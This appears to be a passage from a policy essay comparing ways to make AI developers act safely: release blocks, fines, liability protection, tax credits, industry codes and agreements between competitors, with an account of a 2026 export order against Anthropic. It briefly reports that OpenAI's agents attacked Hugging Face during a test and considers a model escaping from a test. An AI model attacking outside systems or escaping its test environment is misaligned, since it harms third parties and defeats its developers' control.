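Blocking a release removes the gain from releasing early, whereas a developer facing a fine can decide that early release is worth the price. A block is also easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. A regulator might have a 10% chance of punishing a developer for secretly skipping tests, but its chance of noticing that a developer has ignored a public block is close to 100%.

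The power to block a product has prevented great harm in medicine. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the safety evidence was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States. Some of the American cases happened because the manufacturer had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for trials that did not need the agency's approval.

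Release controls for AI have a similar gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that only covered releases would not have applied. A government could also license risky training and testing, but it would need to know what companies do internally, and violations would be much easier to hide than an illegal release.

Release controls also have penalties behind them. American export law allows civil fines of more than $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher, and up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law deliberately. Anthropic complied within hours, so the government did not have to use these penalties. But the penalties are for disobeying an order, and a government that can enforce such orders would not also need to fine companies for testing too little. It might be able to enforce a ban without any financial sanction,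 by imprisoning executives or ordering cloud providers to stop running the model.

### The cost of a withdrawal

The estimated cost of the withdrawal depends on which month's revenue is used, because Anthropic was growing so fast in 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a company figure of $47 billion a year in May. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts it above $65 billion at the end of July. The calculation below assumes $55 billion a year, or about $150 million a day.

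Most of that money came from models that stayed on sale. Willison reproduces July billing data from Ramp, a business credit card issuer. In that data, Fable ranks below Sonnet 4.6, which accounts for 8.3% of spending on Anthropic's products. The table is based on the assumption that the two withdrawn models would have brought in 8% of revenue over the 19 days.

| Event | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
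| A month with no sales of any model | $4.6 billion |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3% of a year's revenue | $1.65 billion |
| The withdrawal, if customers bought nothing instead | about $230 million |
| The withdrawal, if customers used a model at half the price | about $115 million |
| Maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million |

A month without any sales costs a company of any size almost three times the maximum European fine, because the fine is a percentage of annual sales and a month is 8.3% of a year. Fable's withdrawal probably cost Anthropic far less in sales than that fine, since customers could switch to its Opus models, which cost half as much. Anthropic lost less in profit than in sales, because it didn't have to pay for the computing power to run Fable. Even so, the lowest estimate of lost sales is more than 100 times California's maximum fine.

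The effect on investors may have been larger. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its revenue forecast for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion after the order, but cut the low end of its forecast for Anthropic's stock-market value from $750 billion to $627 billion and lowered the chance of a share offering by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%. FutureSearch reversed much of this downgrade when the controls ended. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that investors worry more about another withdrawal than about three weeks of lost sales.

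A company preparing to sell shares therefore has a strong reason to avoid such an order. Bove (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the coming share offering helps explain why Anthropic became more cooperative. But cooperating with officials does not always make models safer.

### Secret rules and political favour

The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe.

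The agreement that ended Anthropic's case gives other companies little help either. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the department negotiated the agreement privately, although it publicly explains many of its other restrictions. Anthropic had complained that nearly all new releases would stop if every model with one narrow flaw in its safeguards had to be withdrawn. Without a published standard, Anthropic's competitors could not know whether the same flaw would force them to withdraw a model.

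The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that a foreigner who uses software on an American company's computers has not traditionally counted as receiving an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter named the models themselves but did not identify any controlled information they would produce.

The more serious objection is that officials could use the power against companies they dislike. Just Security says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly favour a company his family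 had invested in.

Such a power could even make developers less careful. Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If a company expects officials to punish it for refusing dangerous uses of its models, it has a reason to refuse fewer of them.

Fines can be political too, but a government normally has to prove a violation before collecting them, and the company can keep selling during the appeal. An immediate ban harms the company before a violation is proved. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Its support is notable given the losses it suffered,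 although a rule for every company would also remove its fear of being the only one to stop.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would reward safe developers by protecting them from some lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these organisations and submit to yearly audits. If it passed, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could no longer sue the developer for damages.

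A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer whose own model escaped from a test would never have it, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. If the commission found that a certifier had ignored violations, it could cancel the certifier's licence, and every developer relying on that certifier would lose its protection. That risk gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, though the commission might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

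Ball prefers this to ordinary liability because he thinks courts are poorly suited to govern a technology with so many uses. He compares AI developers to telephone companies, which nobody can sue because a customer used their lines for fraud. He also worries that a judge or jury without expertise could delay the whole industry with one bad ruling. But as he acknowledges, many companies with this kind of protection are also heavily regulated, so his comparison supports replacing lawsuits with rules more than it supports having neither.

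The reward's value depends on how much a developer would otherwise pay in lawsuits. Suppose certification costs a developer $30 million a year, including the cost of delays to its models. Certification is worthwhile if it removes $100 million a year in expected damages for misuse, but not if it removes only $5 million. Making lawsuits easier to win would therefore bring more developers into the scheme, and abolishing them would remove its main incentive. Ball himself expects some companies would decline to join if the law merely presumed that certified developers had been careful and let victims try to prove otherwise.

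Certification might also attract business customers, and Ball thinks this could matter more to developers than a standard fine. That benefit wouldn't depend on lawsuits. But a certifier competing for developers' business might give too much weight to the reliability that customers want and too little to harm to strangers.

### Tax credits, contracts and medals

Other rewards do not rely on lawsuits. In AI Frontiers, law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes several, which he calls "catalytic regulation". Developers would get tax credits for safety research, and customers would get a discount, perhaps 10%, for using certified models. Safe developers would also get priority for government contracts, and about three organisations a year would receive a presidential medal.

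A tax credit changes a developer's decision by making safety work cheaper. In the earlier example with no rivals, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm from a disaster spends about $69 million on safety, while the best amount for society is about $300 million. A 25% credit raises its spending to about $98 million. Its spending would reach $300 million only if the government paid 90% of the cost, which equals the share of the harm that falls on other people.

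In principle, a large enough subsidy can have the same effect as damages. In this example, it would cost taxpayers $270 million and cut the expected harm by $900 million. But a company has a strong incentive to describe ordinary research as safety research. Arbel accepts that many safety tests mostly measure a model's general ability, and would rely on audits to separate safety research from ordinary research. A company that lied to get the credit would owe back taxes and penalties, so even this reward needs a sanction against fraud.

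Research credits also don't pay a developer to wait. If releasing a month early is worth $200 million, cheaper tests won't change its decision unless they also eliminate the month's delay. The government could pay developers to delay, but they would then have a reason to announce early launch dates and collect money for missing them.

Arbel's best example of a successful tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led companies to develop hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel thinks AI companies likewise have enough money but spend it on other things. For example, OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got 1–2%. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies could sell the drugs they developed, while an AI developer can't sell the fact that its model didn't help a terrorist.

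The evidence on prestige is weaker. Arbel cites a federal recognition programme whose members receive a flag to display and have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. But the programme admits only workplaces that already have good safety records, so the difference doesn't measure the flag's effect. The history of seat belts is also mixed. Volvo gained a reputation for safety, but Ford had offered seat belts in 1956 and gained little advantage over its competitors.

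Government purchasing can be a powerful incentive when an agency is a large customer. American law already penalizes companies that knowingly deceive the government to get paid, making them owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. But officials can just as easily use contracts to demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

Arbel doesn't expect rewards to be enough for every company. Arbel thinks they could also help by establishing good practices that courts would later use to decide whether a developer had been negligent. Rewards would then make lawsuits more effective instead of replacing them.

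### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without sanctions. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry feared strict new laws. Its main trade association then introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and detailed codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress, and in the programme's early years outside inspectors did not verify the reports. Nor did the association expel companies that fell short during those years.

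King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much pollution to expect from each factory given its size and industry, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

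Pollution fell among both members and non-members, but members did not improve faster, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need of a good reputation. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

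Companies chose whether to join, so the study can't rule out other differences between the groups. Non-members may also have copied good ideas from members, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. But a 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to correct for companies' choices, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants.

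The same two economists found that membership reduced industrial accidents by more than half. One likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. If AI developers behaved similarly, a voluntary code might stop their agents from deleting customers' files but do little to stop their models from helping criminals.

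The nuclear industry's experience was more encouraging. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, spend days watching how a plant operates and then grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn at a meeting with their peers how their plants compare. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s.

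INPO can't fine a plant or close it, but the industry's insurer requires plants to be members and considers their INPO grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close an unsafe plant and fine its owner. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), reports that people in the industry called the commission the "gorilla in the closet".

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed this support. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but it didn't improve enough. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board condemning its managers, and senior executives soon left. INPO knew more about the plant's daily work than the government did, but its criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money every day.

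Even with that support, nobody can say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Power companies also had unusual reasons to cooperate. They rarely competed for customers, so they lost little by sharing safety methods, and another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers face a similar risk of public backlash, but they compete fiercely with each other.

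Some proposals for an AI self-regulatory body copy FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA's work. FINRA can expel members and fine them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. A similar AI body could hire experts quickly and update its rules without waiting for Congress, but it would still use financial sanctions, imposed by a private organisation instead of the government.

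### Promises between competitors

Developers say they want common rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for stronger AI safety rules. A statute would bind its competitors too, so it would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than adopting the same restrictions alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow the development of more capable models only if the whole industry did.

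The most formal agreement so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A developer could therefore decide that outside testing was inappropriate for its next model and release it without violating the agreement. The agreement also has no deadlines and no shared limit on risk.

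On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more demanding system, in which developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. No developer would pass it without showing that its safeguards were good enough. Developers would then set a higher limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with lower perplexity predicts the next word more accurately and usually has more knowledge.

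Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build the dangerous model that the limit was meant to prevent.

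A poor measure also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose a developer could gain $1 billion by secretly exceeding the limit, but would lose $4 billion if its competitors found out and abandoned the agreement. Keeping its promise is more profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. With reliable inspections, the competitors' response might sustain the agreement without fines, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If developers can manipulate the measure, or if one of them expects a lead worth $100 billion, the same threat is far too weak.

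Competitors could also sign a contract requiring anyone who broke the limit to pay the others. But agreeing to hold back their products may break competition law, so governments would probably have to approve the contract. It would not bind Google or Meta unless they joined or a law required them to join.

Some signatories could make their promises enforceable now by writing the agreed limits into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to follow. A developer that exceeded its limit would then risk a penalty, but it could escape the limit by rewriting its framework.
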